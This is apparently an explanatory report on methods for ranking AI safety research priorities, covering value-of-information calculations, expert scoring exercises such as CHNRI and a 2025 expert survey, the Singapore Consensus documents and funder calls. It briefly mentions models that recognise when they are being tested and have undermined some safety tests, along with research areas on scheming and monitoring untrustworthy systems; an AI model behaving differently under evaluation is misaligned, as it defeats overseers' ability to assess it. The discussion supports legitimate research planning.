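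Barrett illustrated the method with two risks, asteroid or comet impacts and nuclear war, and two measures against them, deflecting the object and stockpiling food. A stockpile would help after either an impact or a war, so someone who studied the risks one at a time would undervalue research on stockpiles. Oddly, the formula can give research a positive value even when the same measure is expected to remain the best one. Under the standard formula, such research is worth nothing unless it changes how much of the measure the funder buys.

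### Answers missing from the list

These calculations assume that somebody has listed every state that matters. Rescher's premise that nobody can foresee future answers is a reason to doubt that assumption, and a small omission from the list can reverse a ranking.

Suppose the funder is also considering a second question about the same model, and the company would release the model on any of the listed answers. By the formula the question is worth nothing. But with some probability q, the research reveals something that nobody has listed and that is worth 200. Most of this must come from other decisions, such as how companies train later models, because delaying a misaligned model saves only 85. The second question is worth 200q, and it overtakes the first when

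200q > 1.15, or q > 0.575 per cent

That is about 1 chance in 174. The second question is worth 2 if q is 1 in 100, well above the first question, but only 0.2 if q is 1 in 1,000, well below it. It is hard to imagine what evidence would let a funder choose between those two probabilities. Even if no comparable project had ever produced such a surprise, a funder would need a record of about 520 projects to rule out a rate as high as 0.575 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The surprise's value of 200 is also a guess. If it were 2,000, the second question would need only a tenth of the probability to match the first.

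Economists call this kind of ignorance unawareness. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A company that doesn't know whether its model is misaligned lacks information, but it can still assign a probability to each possibility. It can't do that for a possibility nobody has thought of. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes how some theorists therefore turned from assigning probabilities to representing states of the world that the decision maker can't imagine. In one type of economic model, only the modeler knows the full list of states. Such models are useful for studying how unaware people behave, but a funder has no one who can supply the full list.

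The funder's position is a little better than that number alone suggests, because the first question might produce a surprise too. If both questions are equally likely to reveal something worth 200, this adds the same amount to each and doesn't change their ranking. The second question ranks higher only if its chance of a surprise is more than 0.575 percentage points above the first's. A funder may be able to compare the two chances without being able to estimate either. For example, researchers who spend a year looking inside a model will come across many things they weren't looking for, while a test that returns a pass or a fail gives them fewer opportunities to do so.

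A funder still shouldn't let applicants assert the difference without justifying it. Almost anyone can claim their project has 1 chance in 170 of revealing something enormous, and nobody can prove them wrong. The funder should ask why this project is more likely to do so than its rivals. It can sometimes also make a small first grant to see whether anything unexpected turns up, which is one reason to fund projects in stages.

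### Peirce's economy of research

Few funders could fill in a table of states and losses for every question they consider, so they use shortcuts. Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher Rescher quoted on the chemistry of the stars, published one in 1879 in his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), it was among the first uses of marginal utility (the benefit of one more unit of something). It went almost unnoticed for about a century, until Rescher revived it in the 1970s. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) suggests that it may even have been the earliest work of economics to count as scientific in the modern sense.

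To divide a fixed amount of money, time and energy among several studies, Peirce proposed spending the next unit on whichever study would add the most usefulness per unit spent. He called this ratio the study's economic urgency. A study's urgency falls as work on it proceeds, and once it equals that of another study, the two should continue together.

Suppose that successive millions spent on question A bring gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1, while those spent on question B bring 5, 3, 2 and 1. A funder with $6 million should spend each million where it adds the most, which means spending $3 million on each question, for a gain of 14 from A and 10 from B. A would rank first, but it gets only half the money. To set a budget, the funder therefore needs to know how quickly the gains shrink as well as how the questions rank.

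Peirce worked out the details for measurements, where halving the error takes four times as many observations. Under his assumptions, a study with twice the error is between 8 and 16 times as urgent, while doubling the value of the result or halving the cost of the observations only doubles the urgency. He concluded that ignorance about a question matters far more than the value or cost of the answer. He later advised funders to keep existing research going as long as its trained staff and instruments lasted, but to spend new money mainly on opening new fields.

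The theory assumes that gains shrink smoothly. That suits Peirce's own example, in which he calculated how long to swing a pendulum with its heavy end up and how long with its heavy end down. The assumption doesn't suit the mathematical theory of goals that the funder has been asked to pay for, because nine-tenths of a proof may be useless until somebody supplies the rest. Peirce himself came to think that gains were uneven. He gave the example of Lord Rayleigh, whose small improvement in the measured density of nitrogen led to the discovery of argon. A funder following Peirce's rule would probably have stopped paying for better measurements of nitrogen before Rayleigh made his.

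In *§23. Economy of Research*, a later text, Peirce also concluded that on some subjects it is not worth getting any information at all, because the value of information rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. He had ended the 1879 paper by warning that the economics are "entirely different" for people who do research to win personal distinction. This is a problem for funders, who usually have to ask the researchers themselves how much another year of work would achieve.

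### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, popularised a shortcut that breaks the gain from one more dollar into three factors. One is importance, or scale, and another is tractability. The third is neglectedness, which is how little effort the problem already receives. In the version that *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* sets out, each factor is a ratio:

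Importance = impact gained per percentage of the problem solved

Tractability = percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources

Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources per extra dollar

When somebody multiplies the three, the percentages cancel and leave the impact gained per extra dollar. Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000, so that each per cent is worth 10. A 1 per cent increase in resources would solve 0.1 per cent of the problem, and the field has $20 million, so another $1 million is an increase of 5 per cent:

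10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5

The extra million is worth 5. The formula is true by definition, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that it therefore cannot predict on its own how future work will go. Any prediction depends on the numbers people put in.

The easiest mistake to make is counting neglectedness twice. An expert asked about tractability may think about what another $1 million would achieve, and answer that it would solve 0.5 per cent of the problem. That answer already reflects how small the field is. If the funder then multiplies by neglectedness, the result is 10 × 0.5 × 5 = 25, which is five times too high. The same thing happens when an expert rates a problem as tractable because hardly anyone has tried the easy ideas, and the funder then raises its score again because it is neglected. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks AI safety research areas by importance multiplied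 by tractability, and leaves neglectedness out.

A ranking can also double count importance. Suppose two research projects would each show for certain whether the company's model is misaligned. Each is worth 8.5 on its own, but the two together are still worth 8.5, because the second repeats the first. If the funder ranks both near the top and pays for both, the money spent on the second is wasted. The opposite error, undercounting, can occur when two answers are useful only together. A list that scores each question separately cannot show either relationship.

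The formula can also give impossible results for very small fields. If a field has $10,000, another $1 million is an increase of 10,000 per cent. With the tractability figure above, that would solve 1,000 per cent of the problem. The factors describe small changes, but new questions in AI safety often start with almost no money, so a single grant may multiply the effort many times.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

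Often nobody knows how much work a problem needs, even to within a factor of ten. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* and an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt (2014) looked for a way to estimate the return on work on such problems. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

Cotton-Barratt starts by assuming that each problem has a threshold. Nothing is solved until total spending reaches it, and then everything is. Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude can treat each doubling of spending as equally likely to reach the threshold, between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of a solution by the time spending reaches z is then

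ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the limits are $1 million and $1 billion, there are about ten doublings between them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success. Once the field has spent z without success, the chance that one more unit of money will solve the problem is roughly

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

After $10 million has been spent, the next million has about a 2.2 per cent chance of success. If the upper limit were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the chance would still be about 1.4 per cent. The upper limit is the hardest number to guess, but a tenfold error in it changes the result by only about a third, because the chance depends on the limit's logarithm. Someone who instead used a single best guess of $300 million would conclude that the next million had no chance.

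Cotton-Barratt then found that the three factors fall out of the model, although he hadn't set out to reproduce them. The value of extra money is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, 1/z is neglectedness, and k is tractability. With the rate of current spending in place of the total so far, he made a rough estimate for fusion. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today:

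(0.5 × 1,000) / (5 × ln 100) ≈ 22

Each extra dollar would bring society about $22. He presented this as a reason for a more careful calculation with better numbers.

He also concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, since the logarithm keeps it within a fairly narrow range. This holds for problems that are probably soluble and might turn out to be easy. The chance that a problem can be solved at all is outside the logarithm, so cutting it from 50 to 5 per cent cuts the return on fusion from $22 to $2.20. Cotton-Barratt made the same exception for perpetual motion machines, and for problems certain to need far more work, such as sending people to other stars. Nobody can say yet whether the funder's mathematical theory is impossible or certain to need far more work, but it may be either, so tractability could matter more than anything else for that question.

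In the model, extra money brings the solution forward, and each year gained gives society one more year of benefits. This assumption is reasonable for fusion, but AI safety results often have deadlines. Suppose that a field has spent $10 million, the upper limit is $1 billion, and the answer is needed by a fixed date. If the field will have spent $20 million by then, it has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding in time, and another $1 million adds about 1.1 percentage points. If it will have spent $500 million, its chance is 85 per cent, and another $1 million adds only about 0.04 points. The extra million does 25 times as much good when the deadline is close, even though success is much less likely. A funder who is unsure of the deadline should therefore give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify.

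### Published estimates for AI safety

Most published estimates of what AI safety research is worth leave out part of the calculation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes fairly close to the full calculation. It models a company that has to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind the schedule it would otherwise follow. Whether the company can do both depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

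In Gan's scenario, the risk from the final model has to fall to about a fifty-seventh of its unprotected level. Even with all of its computing power on safety research, the company would need at least 17.2 months to achieve this at the productivity Gan treats as standard. Development can last at most 30 months, so the company can keep its promises on risk and development time only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the standard. If the company plans for nearly the lowest workable productivity, customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If it knew that productivity was at the standard level, it could choose a plan under which they would lose 4.1 per cent.

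Evidence about the productivity of safety research could therefore save customers about 9 per cent of that value if the news is good, which makes the question a strong candidate for a high rank. The value of information also has to include the chance that the news is bad. With even odds, and leaving out any value bad news might have, the figure would be about 4.5 per cent. Gan's inputs are also judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements.

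Other estimates divide the whole field's benefit by the number of researchers. In the cautious estimate from *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, 10,000 researchers save 8.3 million years of life, or 830 years each. In the middle estimate, 2,500 researchers save 12.5 billion years, or 5 million each, which is about 6,000 times as much per researcher. Both figures are averages, and a commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* explains that an average overstates the value of adding one more researcher. A field of 500 people is probably much more than half as likely to avert disaster as a field of 1,000, so later researchers add less than earlier ones.

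Ranking questions is easier than this wide range makes it look. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about how many years of life are at stake and how likely extinction is. Those numbers are the same for two questions about the same danger, so the numbers cancel when a funder compares the two. The funder only has to compare what differs, such as which project is more likely to work and whether anyone would act on the result.

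When the numbers don't cancel, a mistake in one of them can be large and hard to see. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) used a 0.75 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group replied that its estimate had been 25 per cent, which is 33 times as high. Hazem didn't know where the lower figure had come from, had probably not checked it while using the AI model Claude to find sources, and warned that other numbers were likely to be wrong too. A reader commented that the post still basically held up, since the correction made AI safety work look better. It was luck that the error ran in that direction. An error of the same size in the other direction could have reversed the conclusion, and the result would have looked just as exact.

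In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure the value of information directly. They interviewed 21 experts and three people with excellent forecasting records, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions about future events. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A question scored well if the forecasters expected a large change on average, so a question about a shocking event that was almost certain not to happen scored badly. The best question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and governments respond ineffectually, scored 6.34 per cent of the maximum. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites, on whether a major effort to align very capable AI succeeds, scored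 0.28 per cent. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones.

The sample was only eight people, who made quick judgments about very small probabilities. The measure also covers only changes in belief, so it is closer to the expected revision of the 100 beliefs than to the value of the company's test. Most of the high-scoring questions are about events that people can only wait for. A funder cannot pay a researcher to find out this year whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050, but could pay one to work out which decisions should change if it did.

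## Gathering expert judgement into a ranked list

A funder with many questions to compare can also save time by asking experts for rough scores and combining them into a list. Medical researchers have done this often. According to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a panel of 15 experts with World Bank funding met 12 times between 2005 and 2007 to design a way of setting priorities for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). More than 200 published studies have used the method, by the count in *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*.

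### The CHNRI method

The organisers first specify which health problem they care about, who should benefit, how soon they want results, how much risk they will take, and what return they expect. If an AI safety funder skipped this step, some experts would be thinking about next spring's release and others about systems twenty years away, so their average score would not apply to either.

Next, the organisers choose the criteria. The examples in *Ideometrics* amount to five: whether researchers could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or other measure, whether anyone could deliver that measure, whether it would remove a large part of the existing disease, and whether its effects would be fair. The first is close to Hamming's condition that somebody must have a way to attack the problem. Organisers can change the set, and *Research Priorities to Improve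 the Management of Acute Malnutrition in Infants* used seven criteria. Choosing criteria before collecting questions makes it harder to pick criteria that suit a favourite question.

The organisers then ask experts for candidate questions. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, a group of seven asked 348 experts by email for three to five ideas each, and 74 replied. The organisers merge similar ideas and remove duplicates, which gives a few people a lot of influence over the list. In the malnutrition exercise, the organisers drafted the questions themselves from earlier publications and discussions, then cut them to 60.

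The judges are often the people who proposed the questions, as in *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health*, a 2025 exercise for Afghanistan. Other people with a stake in the results can decide how much each criterion counts, which is one of the four stages in *Setting global research priorities for integrated community case management (iCCM)*.

Each judge works alone. In the standard version, the judge answers yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5) for each question on each criterion, or leaves it blank if they don't know enough. The organisers average a question's answers on each criterion, leaving out blanks. The question's final score is the weighted mean of these averages.

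Suppose judges scored the funder's two projects this way, with the criteria adapted to AI safety:

| Criterion | Pathogen test | Mathematical theory |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers could answer it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The answer would lead to an effective safeguard | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Companies could put the safeguard into practice | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The safeguard would remove a large part of the risk | 0.3 | 0.9 |
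| The public would share in the benefit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean with equal weights | 0.66 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the test ranks higher. If the stakeholders count risk reduction twice, the theory ranks higher, with 0.65 to the test's 0.60, even though no expert has changed an answer. The weights can therefore matter as much as the experts' answers. Averaging also has the same weakness as Bromley's scoring scheme, because the theory would still score 0.54 if every judge thought it was unanswerable.

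Organisers also report how far the judges agreed. The usual measure takes the share of judges who gave the most common answer on each criterion, then averages these shares over the criteria. If ten judges are all undecided on a criterion, the score is 0.5 and the agreement is 100 per cent. If five say yes and five say no, the score is still 0.5, but the agreement is 50 per cent. The score alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, which a funder should treat differently. The agreement figure doesn't reflect how the remaining judges answered, so six yes answers and four undecided ones give 60 per cent, as do six yes answers and four noes.

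CHNRI judges rate how likely a question is to meet each criterion, so the score reflects their confidence more than the size of the effect. If every judge is sure that two safeguards would each remove "a large part" of the risk, both get full marks, even if one would remove a fifth of the risk and the other nearly all of it.

### One round or several

In a Delphi exercise, the organisers collect anonymous scores, show the judges how the whole group scored, often with reasons, and ask them to score again. They may repeat this several times. CHNRI judges normally score once, without seeing anyone else's answers. *Setting research priorities to achieve long-term health targets in Iran* explains that working independently limits how much any one judge can influence the others.

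Independence matters because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. Suppose each judge's score is typically off by one point, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The typical error of the average of n judges is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average of ten judges' scores is typically off by 0.32 points if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and by 0.74 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even a million judges would only reduce the error to 0.71 points. A second round in which everyone moves towards the best-known judge's scores can raise the correlation without making anyone better informed.

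But a second round can also correct mistakes. One judge may know that another team is about to publish the pathogen test, which would make a repeat almost worthless. In a single round, that knowledge changes only one score out of ten, but it can change all ten in a Delphi exercise that passes on reasons. Several rounds are therefore more useful when the judges know different facts, and a single round is safer when they are likely to defer to one another. Agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise could come from either learning or deference, and organisers have some chance of telling which if they keep the first-round scores and ask judges why they changed them.

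### The 2025 survey

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *Expert Survey* in May 2025 as the first explicit ranking of research across the whole field of technical AI safety. Its team drew up a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories, largely from one earlier review of the field, and revised the list after talking to about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers to take part, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

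Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and, for areas within them, rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that resolving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The institute multiplied the two average ratings, so a high importance rating could not fully make up for a low tractability rating.

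*Expert Survey* ranks the 76 areas that at least three people rated on both scales. These are some of them, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
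| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Access control for models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Building verifiable AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
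| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The top of the list is mostly practical tests and monitoring, and the bottom is theories of how deep learning works. That broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact order. Three people rated the importance of the top area. If a fourth had given it 3, its product would have fallen to about 19.1, level with the area now in fifth place. The sixth area's position is more reliable, because 16 people rated it and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area.

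The definitions also shaped the result, because an area that needs $200 million or ten years will score low on tractability however valuable it is. The institute therefore published a separate list of areas with high importance and low tractability, most of them in security, and suggested larger and longer programmes for them. Access control had the largest gap between the two ratings.

One respondent worried that work on the top-ranked area would also help companies build more capable models, but the lowest possible rating was 1, so respondents could not use the scales to rate an area as harmful overall.

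### Lists made without scores

Other groups in AI safety have published research agendas without asking judges for scores. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft by a planning committee of eight, who drew on the International AI Safety Report and on agendas from companies, governments and academics. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. This process resembles a Delphi exercise without scores or anonymity. Because the aim was to record broad agreement, a proposal that a few participants thought vital and others thought useless had little chance of a prominent place.

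The Singapore Consensus sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, and leaves out policy research. Its aim was to identify work that rival companies and countries could share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Being easy to share is a reason to cooperate on a question, but it doesn't make the question more important than one that rivals would rather keep to themselves.

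The organisers repeated the process in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they moved societal resilience (preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention misses) from the section on control to a new fourth area, explaining that incidents of misuse and malfunction had become more common. They also gave more prominence to openly downloadable models, because these were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks. They did the same for models that recognise when they are being tested, because these had already undermined some safety tests.

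The 2026 document also separates problems that need research from problems that need action. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, with standards and adoption as the main obstacles. A survey that asks only how serious a harm is could rank such a problem near the top and send money to researchers when the real need is for companies to use existing methods.

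The UK government's AI Security Institute runs The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and giving them acceptable goals. Its organisers say they deliberately chose areas that AI safety researchers underrate. A poll of those researchers could not have produced this list, because they would have ranked these areas low.

The institute's own alignment team looks for gaps by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. UK AISI says the team takes a promising approach, works out what a safety case for it would need, and finds the steps that nobody can yet support. The team expects to turn many of these gaps into well-defined problems for existing fields. This gives each question a clear purpose, but a question matters only if the approach behind it is good.

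UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the fund's questions by academic discipline and doesn't rank them. UK AISI warns that some areas have more detail because the institute and its collaborators have worked on them, not because they matter more. For instance, many of the questions concern debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge the answers.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, came closer to a ranking. In early 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, and its staff chose 21 areas after consulting technical advisers. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) marks eight favourite areas with a star and three with a dagger, which means that proposals must meet a high standard. The other ten are unmarked. Three grades are crude, but they don't imply a precision that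 nobody has, as ranking a product of 20.22 above one of 20.19 does.

The staff gave two scenarios as their reasons. In one, AI agents with roughly human abilities come into wide use within a few years and have goals that conflict with those of their developers. In the other, safety methods that worked on weaker systems fail on systems far beyond human ability. The staff also acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas their evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the objectively most important ones. One of the daggers marked conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, including which research approaches show the most promise, so research on how to rank AI safety research was among the hardest to get funded.

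### Two projects on four lists

The lists agree on a good deal. Detecting abilities or intentions that a model hides ranks sixth in the 2025 survey, is a starred area in Open Philanthropy's call, and is an urgent problem in the 2026 Singapore document. All three also include ways of monitoring AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate panels would be. The survey and the first Singapore document both drew on the same review of the field. At least two researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Nouha Dziri, contributed to the Singapore document and gave feedback on the survey. Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, pioneered much of the work on monitoring untrustworthy systems, and Open Philanthropy is among its funders. The agreement may well be justified, but the correlation between these lists in the averaging formula is noticeably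 above zero.

The funder's two projects would do much better on some lists than on others. The pathogen test belongs to the second-ranked area in the survey, and the 2026 Singapore document also calls for studies of how much a model helps an attacker. But the test is not among Open Philanthropy's 21 areas, and it falls outside the Alignment Project, which is about AI systems that act against human wishes by themselves. Neither omission shows that these funders thought the test unimportant. Open Philanthropy, for example, separately requested tests of what models can do.

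The survey item closest to the mathematical theory is the implicit bias of training algorithms, their tendency to settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well. It ranked 75th out of 76. Yet Open Philanthropy listed theoretical work on nearly the same subject as one of its 21 areas, because such work might show how likely models are to scheme against their developers. The survey's respondents had a budget of $10 million and a period of two years in mind, while Open Philanthropy's second scenario calls for basic research, which the organization acknowledged can take decades to become useful. These different goals and deadlines are enough to explain most of the gap without either ranking being mistaken.

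Experts with different forecasts can give different answers to the same question. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on threats to humanity's survival surveyed attendees, and 59 let them publish their answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports how respondents rated whether various risks should get more or fewer resources, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". The risk that misaligned AI takes over scored −0.14 on average, which describes neither of two groups well: those who expected AI able to do over 90 per cent of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while those who expected such AI later leaned clearly towards spending less. The groups may also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that their forecasts caused the split.

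The same respondents could each pick up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came top, while technical safety research came tenth, picked by only 15 per cent. The other lists could not have shown this, because their organisers had left policy out. The question was also about where extra resources should go, so respondents could think technical research vital but not pick it because they thought it was already better supplied than advocacy.

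Readers of the results criticised the choice of judges. One commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, given them essays arguing that humans might use AI to seize power, and then reported that leaders agreed this risk deserved more attention (it scored +0.78). One of the people who ran the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that attendees' own votes had made some of those essays prominent. Polling people before and after they read the essays would have settled much of the argument. The commenter also suspected that some respondents had imagined every budget growing while others had imagined dividing a fixed sum, which would make their scores hard to compare.

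The effects of goals, forecasts and judges are hard to separate because all three usually change from one list to the next. Giving the same questions to different groups would allow a cleaner comparison. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) put the same polls about alignment disputes to 14 researchers and then to readers of an online forum. They plan to report the differences later. Nobody seems to have made this kind of comparison yet for a list of research priorities.

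### Experts scoring their own field

Experts have reasons to rate their own subject highly. They chose to work on it, they know its promising ideas better than anyone else, and they may want the funding. The 2025 survey was especially prone to this bias because its team mainly invited researchers whose papers it had picked as examples of each area, and asked them to rate only what they knew.

The team hoped this would at least spread the bias evenly. If every expert added half a point, the order would hardly change. But suppose only one area's specialists score it half a point too high on both scales. If their area deserves 3.5 on each, it gets 4 on each, and its product rises from 12.25 to 16. That would lift it from about 51st place to about 19th on the survey's list.

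Not all specialists favour their own field. The three lowest-ranked areas are all in the category for understanding deep learning, and only people who had picked that category as their own expertise rated them. They gave two of the three areas 2 out of 5 for importance. This could mean that own-field bias is weaker than feared, or that specialists in some fields are much franker about their field's limits than specialists in others, which would distort a ranking more than a bias that everyone shares. Each area had only three raters and the answers were anonymous, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

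The survey team proposed inviting a wider range of people and recording each respondent's exact field, so that analysts could compare insiders' scores with everyone else's. They did not test either remedy. Adding scientists from neighbouring fields to the panel, as Weinberg advised, would provide scores for comparison, though these scientists would know less about whether a problem can be solved. A funder could ask insiders mainly about tractability and scientists from neighbouring fields mainly about importance.

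### Broad areas and precise questions

A broad area has more ways to turn out important than a precise question does. Suppose an area contains five questions, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of leading to a major reduction in risk. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A judge could therefore reasonably agree strongly that the area matters while disagreeing that any particular question in it does, and a funder still has to choose which questions to pay for.

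Judges may rate a broad area higher than the specific questions inside it. In the 2025 survey, oversight of AI agents came fourth, while four particular methods of overseeing AI systems came 32nd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. The gap could also have arisen because those methods are less promising or because different people rated them. To measure the effect, organisers could ask half of the judges to rate an area as a whole and the other half to rate the questions inside it.

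The usual remedy is to write all the entries at about the same level of detail. The organisers of the malnutrition exercise did this by phrasing entries carefully and merging overlapping ideas. The survey team's fixed sum of $10 million for every area also helps. It would cover less of a broad area, so judges who take the amount seriously should give that area a lower tractability score.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) narrows each of its 21 research areas with conditions. Under "jailbreaks", for example, applicants had to study inputs that make a model competently pursue a harmful goal, not inputs that merely confuse it, because the staff expected simple mistakes to become rarer as models improved. Specific conditions like this rule out more proposals than a broad topic such as "oversight", which almost any proposal can claim to address. However, none of these organisers checked whether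 greater precision changed their rankings.

### What an average hides

Access control and verifiable architectures both scored 13.06 in the survey, but for different reasons. Raters thought access control was very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Verifiable architectures had middling averages because its 12 raters disagreed more than those for any other area. The variance was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, on a scale where variance cannot go much above 4, so some raters must have thought the work close to hopeless and others close to essential.

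Anyone who believes, as Rescher did, that experts tend to dismiss radical ideas should look closely at areas like that one. The few enthusiasts may have seen something the others missed, or they may favour the area because they work on it. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but they help identify where talking to the judges would be most useful. The survey team suggested follow-up interviews or workshops to find out why people had answered as they did.

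For this reason, CHNRI organisers publish an agreement figure alongside the scores. The survey reports variances only for the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the least, so readers can't check the other 61. Publishing how many people gave each rating would take almost no work, and would let a funder who likes risky bets make a different ranking from the same answers. It wouldn't improve the original ranking, and readers who look only at the ranks, as most do, would still miss the disagreement.

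### Questions that nobody scored

The survey left 29 of its 105 areas unranked, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because too few people had rated them. These areas are missing because of who answered the survey, but a reader who looks only at the ranked list could easily take their absence for a low score. The team had invited 45 more experts in February 2025 to fill in missing ratings, but many gaps remained.

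Tests of whether AI can automate AI research were also among the unranked areas. By mid-2026, companies were using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus listed measures of how far AI research had been automated among its priorities. The survey team had already thought of testing for this automation, so they would only have needed more raters to rank it.

Adding raters doesn't help with a question that isn't on the list. The survey team asked respondents what was missing, and they named 16 more research directions. Nobody rated these, because the suggestions arrived with the scores. CHNRI organisers reduce the problem by collecting ideas from many people before scoring starts. A survey team could do the same or run a second round with the new entries. The institute also considered keeping its survey open permanently so that people could add areas as they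 arose.

Revising the list regularly is another remedy, but the two Singapore documents show its limits. The organisers turned a topic from the 2025 version into a new section on societal resilience after incidents had shown that it was needed. This brought the list up to date, but only after the events.

Open Philanthropy and UK AISI therefore invited proposals on subjects they hadn't listed, although Open Philanthropy said it would give priority to the listed ones. Applicants could then submit questions that no judge had thought of and have them considered on their merits. But the same evaluators would judge them, with the same idea of what a promising question looks like.

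## How well advance judgements have predicted later importance

A funder who ranks questions by expert scores assumes that experts can foresee which work will matter. Researchers can check this assumption in peer review by comparing reviewers' scores, which funders and journals have recorded for decades, with how often other papers later cited the work. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers score a proposal or a finished paper, so the score also reflects the method, the writing and sometimes the applicant's reputation.

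### Grant scores and later citations

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, panels of specialists score grant applications. The NIH converts the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best, and pays for projects roughly in that order until the money runs out. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the percentiles with the later results of more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers and 14 per cent fewer patents.

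Reputation could produce the same pattern, since famous applicants may get both good scores and many citations. Li and Agha therefore compared applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants, degrees and institutions. The difference in citations fell from about 20 per cent to 15 per cent when they adjusted for publication records and hardly changed with the other adjustments, so the panels had apparently noticed something in the proposals that wasn't on the applicants' CVs.

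Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 projects with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Within that group, the percentile explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If one project were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited project would have the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 projects with a percentile of 0, the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

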